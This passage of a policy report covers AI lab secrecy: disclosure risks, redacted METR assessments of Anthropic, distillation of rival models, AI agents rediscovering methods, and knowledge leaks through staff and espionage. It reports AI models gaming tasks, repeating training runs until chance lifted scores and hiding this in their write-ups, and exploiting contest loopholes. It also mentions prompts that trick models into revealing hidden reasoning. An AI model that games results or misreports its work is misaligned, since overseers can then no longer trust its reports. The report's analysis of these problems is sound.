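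Defenders of openness can answer that attackers would soon have had the method anyway. The disagreement is often about whether this is true, which depends on the method. Publication may speed up the spread of a refinement by a few weeks if several companies are about to find it independently, but it could speed up the spread of something like the transformer, which nobody else was close to publishing, by years.

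### Arguments for withholding

Publishing a method makes it available to everyone, including people who would use it to build weapons or break into computers. The danger depends on what else those people would need to gain a harmful capability, and it is greatest for post-training methods that don't require a large training run.

Bostrom's main long-run concern was that openness would shorten the leader's lead. He drew on a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a caution level, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

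Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker team will then give up nearly all its caution if that lets it win, so the leader can be sure of winning only if its caution doesn't exceed its lead. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses a caution level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If its methods become public and the lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

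These numbers have no real units, and real companies probably don't consider losing as bad as a catastrophe. If both teams minded losing only half as much, a lead of 0.3 would again allow caution of 0.6. Agreements and trust between competitors can therefore restore some of the safety lost when a lead shrinks. In the model, teams can also become more reckless when they know exactly how capable their rivals are, which is why Bostrom had doubts about being open about capabilities as well as methods.

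A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leading company uses the extra time to be cautious. It could instead use the time to get further ahead or sell more of its product, and outsiders who can't see inside the company will find it hard to tell which it is doing. Companies that defend secrecy by pointing to their lead are therefore asking outsiders to trust them, even though secrecy makes it hard to show that they deserve that trust.

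A company also has a reason to wait when it is unsure whether to publish, because it can publish a method later but can't take back a paper that thousands of people have copied. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several parties can each take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose ten companies have the same dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom and his coauthors recommended that anyone in this position give weight to what the others have decided.

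If ten companies have already found a method, an eleventh will probably find it soon, so the ten achieve little by withholding it. Publishing late also loses some of a method's benefits, because methods become outdated. A safety technique that a company publishes a year late may no longer work on the models people are using by then.

The case for withholding a method is therefore strongest when the method is powerful, few others are close to finding it, it works on models anyone can download, and it reveals no flaw that defenders could fix. Most of what companies now keep secret probably doesn't fit this description. Data mixes, learning rates and ordinary refinements are commercially valuable, and publishing one of them would slightly speed up competitors, but it would rarely be enough on its own to give anyone a dangerous capability. The argument about leads can still apply to many of them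 taken together.

### When overseers can't see the evidence

A company that hides its methods from competitors also hides them from people who want to know whether its work is safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can test the results.

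METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that between August and October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

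Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions covered confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers saw a much weaker case than METR did. The main public evidence is a combined score from many tests, which rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how hard the tests are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader with only this evidence could reasonably conclude that little had changed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no clear obstacle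 of this kind, but outsiders cannot check that finding.

Anthropic's public statements had been even less informative. In its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with all of this, but readers could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

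The difference mattered because the company's safety policy tied an early-warning threshold to the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work, and found five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. It judged that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had redacted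 nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

The subject of the investigation seems to explain the difference. Evaluators can judge whether a model might sabotage its users' work mostly from how it behaves, which the company can describe without revealing how it trained the model. But to judge whether AI is speeding up research, they need to know which experiments the company now runs, what they cost and which steps still take a long time, all of which a competitor would also want to know. As companies use AI for more of their research, more of the evidence about risk is likely to be information that competitors want.

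Outside checks do find mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

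The House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of METR's assessment. Pip White, who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December 2026. White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make the assessment hard for others to verify, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

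The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify refusing a parliamentary committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

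### Oversight without publication

Anthropic's preferred remedy is to give evaluators access that the public does not get. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. If several evaluators examined the same evidence and reached their conclusions separately, the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

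Each evaluator is also one more place from which a method could leak. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 somebody stole a key it used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

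Private access also prevents outsiders from assessing the evaluator's judgements, a less obvious weakness that Ajeya Cotra of METR described before the assessment appeared. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that scientists don't yet know how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator has to make difficult judgements rather than check a company's claims against an agreed standard. If outsiders can't see the evidence behind those judgements, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and nobody would notice.

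Cotra gives another reason for companies to publish evidence. They learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally awkward. She wants them to publish enough detail about how they monitor and align their models for others to copy it. Anthropic redacts evidence for the opposite reason, to keep others from copying. Both are right about how companies learn, and a sensible policy would treat methods for catching a misbehaving model differently from methods for training a better one. Some methods will do both, however, as reinforcement learning from human feedback shows.

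Showing the evidence to legislators in confidence is a middle option between private access and full publication. A legislative committee can question the company and the evaluator, and unlike an evaluator it answers to voters. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress obtain the full assessment through its power to demand documents. Few legislators could judge training data unaided, so they would need technical staff, who would need the same protection against spies. In a note on what companies should disclose, METR suggested similar tiers, with some information going to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also acknowledged a risk that companies would stop looking for dangers if they had to report whatever they found.

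Companies can also publish facts about risk without revealing their methods. The public would have learned much more from "Our central estimate is just below two, and it may be higher" than from "not yet by a factor of 2", and the fuller statement contains nothing that an engineer could use. The same is true of the date when a model became available inside the company, how far its abilities exceed those of released models, and whether it has crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. In a race, competitors who learn even these facts may hurry because they can see how fast the leader is moving. But White's letter already confirms the figure of about two, so Anthropic evidently accepts that risk for its headline result.

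As a safeguard, METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Redactions could also expire. If most training details lose their commercial value within a year or two, a company could agree in advance to release the full text after that time, and other scientists could then check whether the evaluator had judged well. That would be too late to influence decisions about those models, but it would give evaluators a reason to be careful and help the public learn which evaluators deserve trust.

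## Rebuilding a method from a released product

A company that publishes nothing about its methods still has to sell products, and competitors can buy them. Competitors can learn from a product that an approach works, and they can train their own models on the product's outputs. They may also find the same method through their own research, which secrecy can't prevent.

### Learning that something works

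In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely sold model that reasons at length before it answers. Buck Shlegeris traces the work behind it to an internal project called Q*, which news reports first mentioned in November 2023, so the work was at least ten months old when o1 was released.

Other companies had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a tenth as much compute as o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic rebuilt the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic didn't sell a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is right, most of its delay came from turning the method into a product.

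OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained o1, but the release still narrowed the search for the method. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, and that the model's scores rose both with more training and with more time to think. Customers could also see which kinds of problem the model had become good at. Even with these hints, DeepSeek had a lot to work out when it developed R1, and two of the approaches it tried failed.

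The release also gave competitors a reason to try rebuilding the method. Rumours about Q* had circulated for ten months, but outsiders didn't know how good the results were, so they had little reason to take staff and chips off other projects. Companies seem to have learned less from talking to each other than OpenAI expected. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method.

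The timing fits this account but doesn't prove it. The copies appeared soon after the release rather than during the months of rumour. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning technique it would use for R1, so it might have built a reasoning model anyway, only later.

AlphaFold 2 shows more clearly how far a competitor can get with only an outline of a method. The program, built by DeepMind, won a protein-prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020. A small academic team then set out to match it, knowing only its general design. They knew that it went straight from sets of related protein sequences to a finished structure, that it used attention, and that one component treated three-dimensional shapes the same way however they were rotated. They didn't know the exact network design or how DeepMind had measured errors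 during training.

The academics built their own program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% for similarity to the true structure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, so the ten-point gap may reflect less compute as well as not knowing every detail of DeepMind's method.

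Both products succeeded publicly at tasks where success is easy to measure. The effects of most methods are harder to see. A better data filter, for example, improves a model slightly, but customers can't separate that improvement from the effects of many other changes, so competitors may not know there is anything to copy.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and collects the answers. The developer then removes wrong, repetitive or badly written answers, often using another model. Finally, the developer trains its own model, the student, to give the remaining answers to the same questions.

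A project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how little data this can take. Reuters described it in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), an investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024 the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers because they can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it.

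When Google researchers developed distillation in 2015, they trained the student model on the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible output. Customers of a commercial model mostly see only the text it produces, which carries less information, but a student can still learn a lot from text alone. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash models.

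The best public evidence on what distillation transfers comes from R1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Ho compared their scores:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
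| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a contest for strong American school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. The largest student model kept most of R1's ability on all three. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

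Ho used results like these to estimate how much compute distillation saves. It cut the pre-training compute needed to reach the same score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. A saving that varies so much between tests is a poor guide to general ability, so he also looked at broader comparisons. Olmo 3, which was trained partly with distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

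Ho called this evidence shoddy, but guessed from it that distillation could give a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities. A threefold saving would equal about 13 months of progress in methods at the historical rate, or about six months at his best guess of the recent rate. Distilling a competitor's model could therefore help more than stealing four months' worth of its methods.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, describes developers using stronger models as teachers not only to write answers but also to clean training data and grade their own model's work during reinforcement learning. Grading by a stronger model matters most for hard tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a whole software project has been correctly translated into another programming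 language.

### What the student doesn't learn

Distillation transfers a model's behaviour but not the recipe that produced it. A developer who trains on R1's answers gets a model that reasons in a similar style, but can't learn from those answers how DeepSeek mixed its data, which rewards it used or which experiments failed. The developer still has to build a base model or start from one that somebody else has released. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of production, but that nobody can use it to steal a complete model.

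Copied behaviour can also be narrow. Small distilled models often do worse when a question depends on recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to particular tests. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning in addition to distillation. A company that distils will probably still have to build practice tasks for its model and run the reinforcement learning itself.

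A student can't overtake its teacher by imitation alone, and its developer needs a new teacher for each further step. The researchers in Shanghai warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued in April 2026 that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

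Distillation can make a company's existing methods work better, even though it doesn't reveal new ones. CNAS points out that a model trained on a teacher's answers can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so the developer's own methods improve it more. Once one company has distilled an American model and released the weights, others can distil from that copy without using the original.

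### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described large distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic gave the most detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

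Lambert estimated that the exchanges with Claude totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is at most about 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but many times the 4 billion it used to turn Qwen models into reasoning models. If the data made a difference, it was probably in post-training.

The US government went much further than the companies. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning about distillation. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They wrote that distillation was the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training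 cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, yet the agencies listed both among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The original R1 and V3 came out long before either model, but DeepSeek also released updated versions, which may be what the agencies meant. In that case, distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't explain how DeepSeek first caught up with o1.

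American officials had already raised the general complaint with Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this may be breaking a contract.

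Sources disagree mainly about how much distillation has helped. The same US official said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner testified in April, before the agencies' warning, that several other factors were at least as important. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the primary one.

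CNAS explains why nobody can settle this from outside. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars it would cost. The pattern of results doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, which one would expect whether their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to copy or had concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

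CNAS nevertheless considers the evidence strong enough to act on, partly because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation didn't help them. This shows that distillation is worth its price, which is low. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of output from its mid-priced Sonnet models, so the 100 billion tokens that Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained would cost $1.5 million. A company would pay that for a modest improvement, so the scale of the campaigns is good evidence that distillation helps, but only weak evidence that it is central to any company's strategy.

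### Finding the same method independently

Competitors sometimes find a method without help from a released product. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew that developers should train smaller models on more data before DeepMind published the finding in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet about it, and they lost their advantage when DeepMind published.

Useful methods also come from outside the large companies. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. The contest produced Muon, a better procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. METR (2026) notes that developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. If a company had discovered Muon earlier and kept it secret, it would have lost its advantage when the contest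 made the method public.

AI could make rediscovery much more common, since a company could have thousands of agents look for methods that its competitors may already have. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could rediscover a recent post-training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that improved on a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

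Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their write-ups.

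In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read it during their training. None of the three matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. A written description wasn't enough for these agents to make the method work, which suggests that tacit knowledge still gives some protection against a rival that relies on AI to use what it has stolen.

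In one respect, the test was harder than catching up with a competitor. The agents had to find something as good as SDPO with no clue about where to look, while a company that studies a rival's product often has clues.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models, given 12 hours and powerful chips, fell short of the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research problems.

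Agents do far better when they have a single score to improve and get quick feedback. In May 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 training runs in one version of the nanoGPT contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the best of them reached the target in 2,930 training steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

People then lowered the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested whether models could find such improvements without seeing anyone else's. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times, starting from 3,290 steps and without internet access. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. The next best model closed 54%. No model invented a fundamentally new method, and every successful idea resembled something in the published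 literature. The models mostly had the same ideas, and the best ones did better because they tested them more carefully.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how the model Fable found a new technique in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible and cut the best time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work.

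These results suggest that AI will shorten the time some methods stay secret sooner than it does for others. Agents are already good at finding ordinary refinements to training, which make up much of what companies keep secret. A change as large as the transformer still looks much harder to rediscover this way. Prime Intellect doubts that everything agents find in small contests would work in large models, although Muon, an optimizer that came from such a contest, did.

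AI also helps people who do the research themselves. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. If that held for research in general, a competitor with the better model would take little more than half as long to work out a method as one with the older model.

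### Defences at the public interface

A company can't stop a competitor from making its own discoveries, but it can limit what its products reveal. OpenAI shows customers a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full text, and many American developers now do something similar. This denies competitors the most useful training data, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. But CNAS reports that people still trick models into revealing their reasoning, and Google found more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign that tried to do so. Competitors can also train on the final answers, as the Shanghai team did with o1. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how a model reached its conclusion.

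Researchers have also inferred parts of a commercial model's design from its public interface.

Companies look for bulk querying by checking who owns an account, where its traffic comes from, what its prompts contain and how its use changes over time. Such checks have exposed several large campaigns, but accounts in the Claude campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which doesn't look very different from ordinary heavy use. Resellers mix the traffic of many customers and replace accounts as fast as companies close them. One Chinese reseller lists the cost of bans among its normal operating expenses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

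The developer may not see the traffic. Many customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their questions and answers with the companies that make the models. A campaign spread over several providers can therefore look small to each of them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI want companies to pool what they know, which would help but would also weaken the privacy that business customers pay for.

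Stricter detection flags more innocent customers, a drawback that Toner stressed in her testimony. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to competitors. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 21,600 competitor accounts and about 100,000 ordinary ones. Closing all the flagged accounts would drive away legitimate customers, and investigating each one would take a large staff.

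The three agencies also recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them without revealing that they have been caught. But if the detector is no better than the one in the example, most of the people who get worse answers will be paying customers who have done nothing wrong and don't know their answers have been changed.

A company protects its methods best by not releasing the model at all. Competitors then can't distil it, and if the company also keeps quiet about its results, they don't learn that the method works. But the company gives up the revenue, and a competitor may launch first. Shlegeris thinks competition would now prevent OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. He expects this pressure to ease if one company gets well ahead by using its AI to speed up its research. That company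 could keep its best models for internal use, and outsiders would then know much less about what the most capable systems can do.

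## How knowledge leaves through staff, break-ins and mistakes

A company that keeps its best model off the market still has to store its methods on computers, show parts of them to suppliers and share them with the engineers who use them. A method can leak through any of these, and the company may never find out.

### The routes RAND identified

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed the ways somebody could obtain a method without permission. They adapted an earlier RAND study of how attackers might steal model weights, with help from 20 specialists. Ten of the specialists met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten answered in writing. The list has 44 routes in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from the RAND study. The other six are new, mostly because one person can explain a method to another or read it off a screen, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

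| Category | Number of routes | Routes added for methods |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | None |
| Using other people's passwords and keys | 3 | None |
| Breaking the system that controls access | 2 | None |
| Getting round that system | 2 | None |
| Attacking AI software | 5 | Planting data that makes a model leak |
| Influencing or recruiting people | 7 | Former employees; drawing people out in conversation |
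| Tapping networks, watching and listening | 9 | Surveillance from outside a building; surveillance from inside |
| Getting physical access to equipment | 9 | Reading over someone's shoulder |
| Compromising suppliers | 4 | None |

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attacker is one person with some security skills, a few days and up to $1,000. OC3 covers both criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million and single employees who already have access. An OC5 attack is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The specialists judged which of these attackers could use each route, and RAND converted their answers into scores.

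They thought even an amateur (OC1) attacker could feasibly use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with the free software that most AI developers build on. These routes take little skill because they rely on the company's own mistakes. Tampering with hardware is much harder for an amateur, who rarely has access to a factory or a long-term presence near the equipment.

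The workshop participants worried most about attacks that work through human sources. Three of the 20 specialists were experts in such attacks, which may explain some of this emphasis. But methods are also unusually exposed to them. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. A similar device in the right meeting room could pick up a whole method.

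The scores measure whether an attacker could use a route, not how often anyone does. There is much less evidence of how often this happens, and most of it comes from court cases and news reports.

### Job moves and conversation

Methods probably leave most often when people change employers. Engineers remember the methods they used, and according to RAND, former employees may not realise that some of this knowledge is confidential. Someone whose old team spent months on a data filter that failed will steer a new team away from the same idea, and may think of this as experience rather than a secret. Others pass on methods deliberately, to get ahead in a new job or because they object to what their old employer is doing.

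Companies have trouble using the courts to stop departing staff from taking knowledge to competitors. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who left xAI for OpenAI had taken confidential information with them. xAI had also sued one of its former engineers, who intended to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI.

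xAI's complaint had two gaps, which Lin described in a passage quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). It contained no facts to suggest that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets in their new jobs. xAI filed an amended complaint, and in June Lin dismissed that too, this time without the option of another attempt. She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

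Lin was ruling on OpenAI's conduct, so her decision doesn't establish what the eight people knew or took, but it shows how little evidence a former employer may be able to offer. Former staff can pass on a method by talking about past work, without copying a file, and their old employer can't see what they are doing at a competitor.

Current employees give away information too. RAND's specialists were concerned about conference talks, poster sessions and dinners, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Sometimes the other person is steering the conversation to get information, which intelligence services call elicitation. The questioner makes it feel like ordinary shop talk and never reveals why they are interested. This can happen in technical forums and group chats as well as in person. The employee doesn't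 knowingly break any rule, so a company won't find this kind of leak by looking for disloyal staff.

People usually reveal only part of a method in conversation, but even that can be useful. A remark at a party might show that a team has dropped one approach for another, which could save a competitor weeks of experiments.

### Recruitment by states

A state that wants more than stray remarks can recruit somebody who already has access. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of conviction. RAND's list also includes extortion, romantic relationships, and training an agent to become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. Such training takes years, but a state may already have suitable people it trained for another purpose.

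A state can also pressure the company itself, for example through an investment or grant that looks harmless at first but that the state later uses to demand access. Employees who then hand over the method may be following their managers' instructions.

There is little public evidence of how often states do any of this at AI companies, because successful operations stay secret and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep quiet. The best-documented theft of AI production knowledge by an employee appears to have been largely the thief's own idea.

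### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs the company's supercomputing data centres, so his job gave him access to much of what he later took.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him. The company had offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had copied more than 1,000 files, and by the end of that month he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In November he circulated a document there that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either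 company.

Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, which covered the chips that Google designs for AI, the cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one computer. The secrets concerned the systems used to train models, not how to make any particular model. This production knowledge is still valuable because a company with plenty of chips gets much less out of them if it can't run them together efficiently.

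To guard against this kind of theft, Google limited the relevant documents to staff who needed them for their work, logged file transfers, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Google still took 19 months to discover the main theft.

The first warning came in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It then searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

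Google's logs had therefore contained evidence of the theft for more than a year before anyone had a reason to look. The information that exposed Ding came from outside the company's systems, when he pitched to investors.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts.

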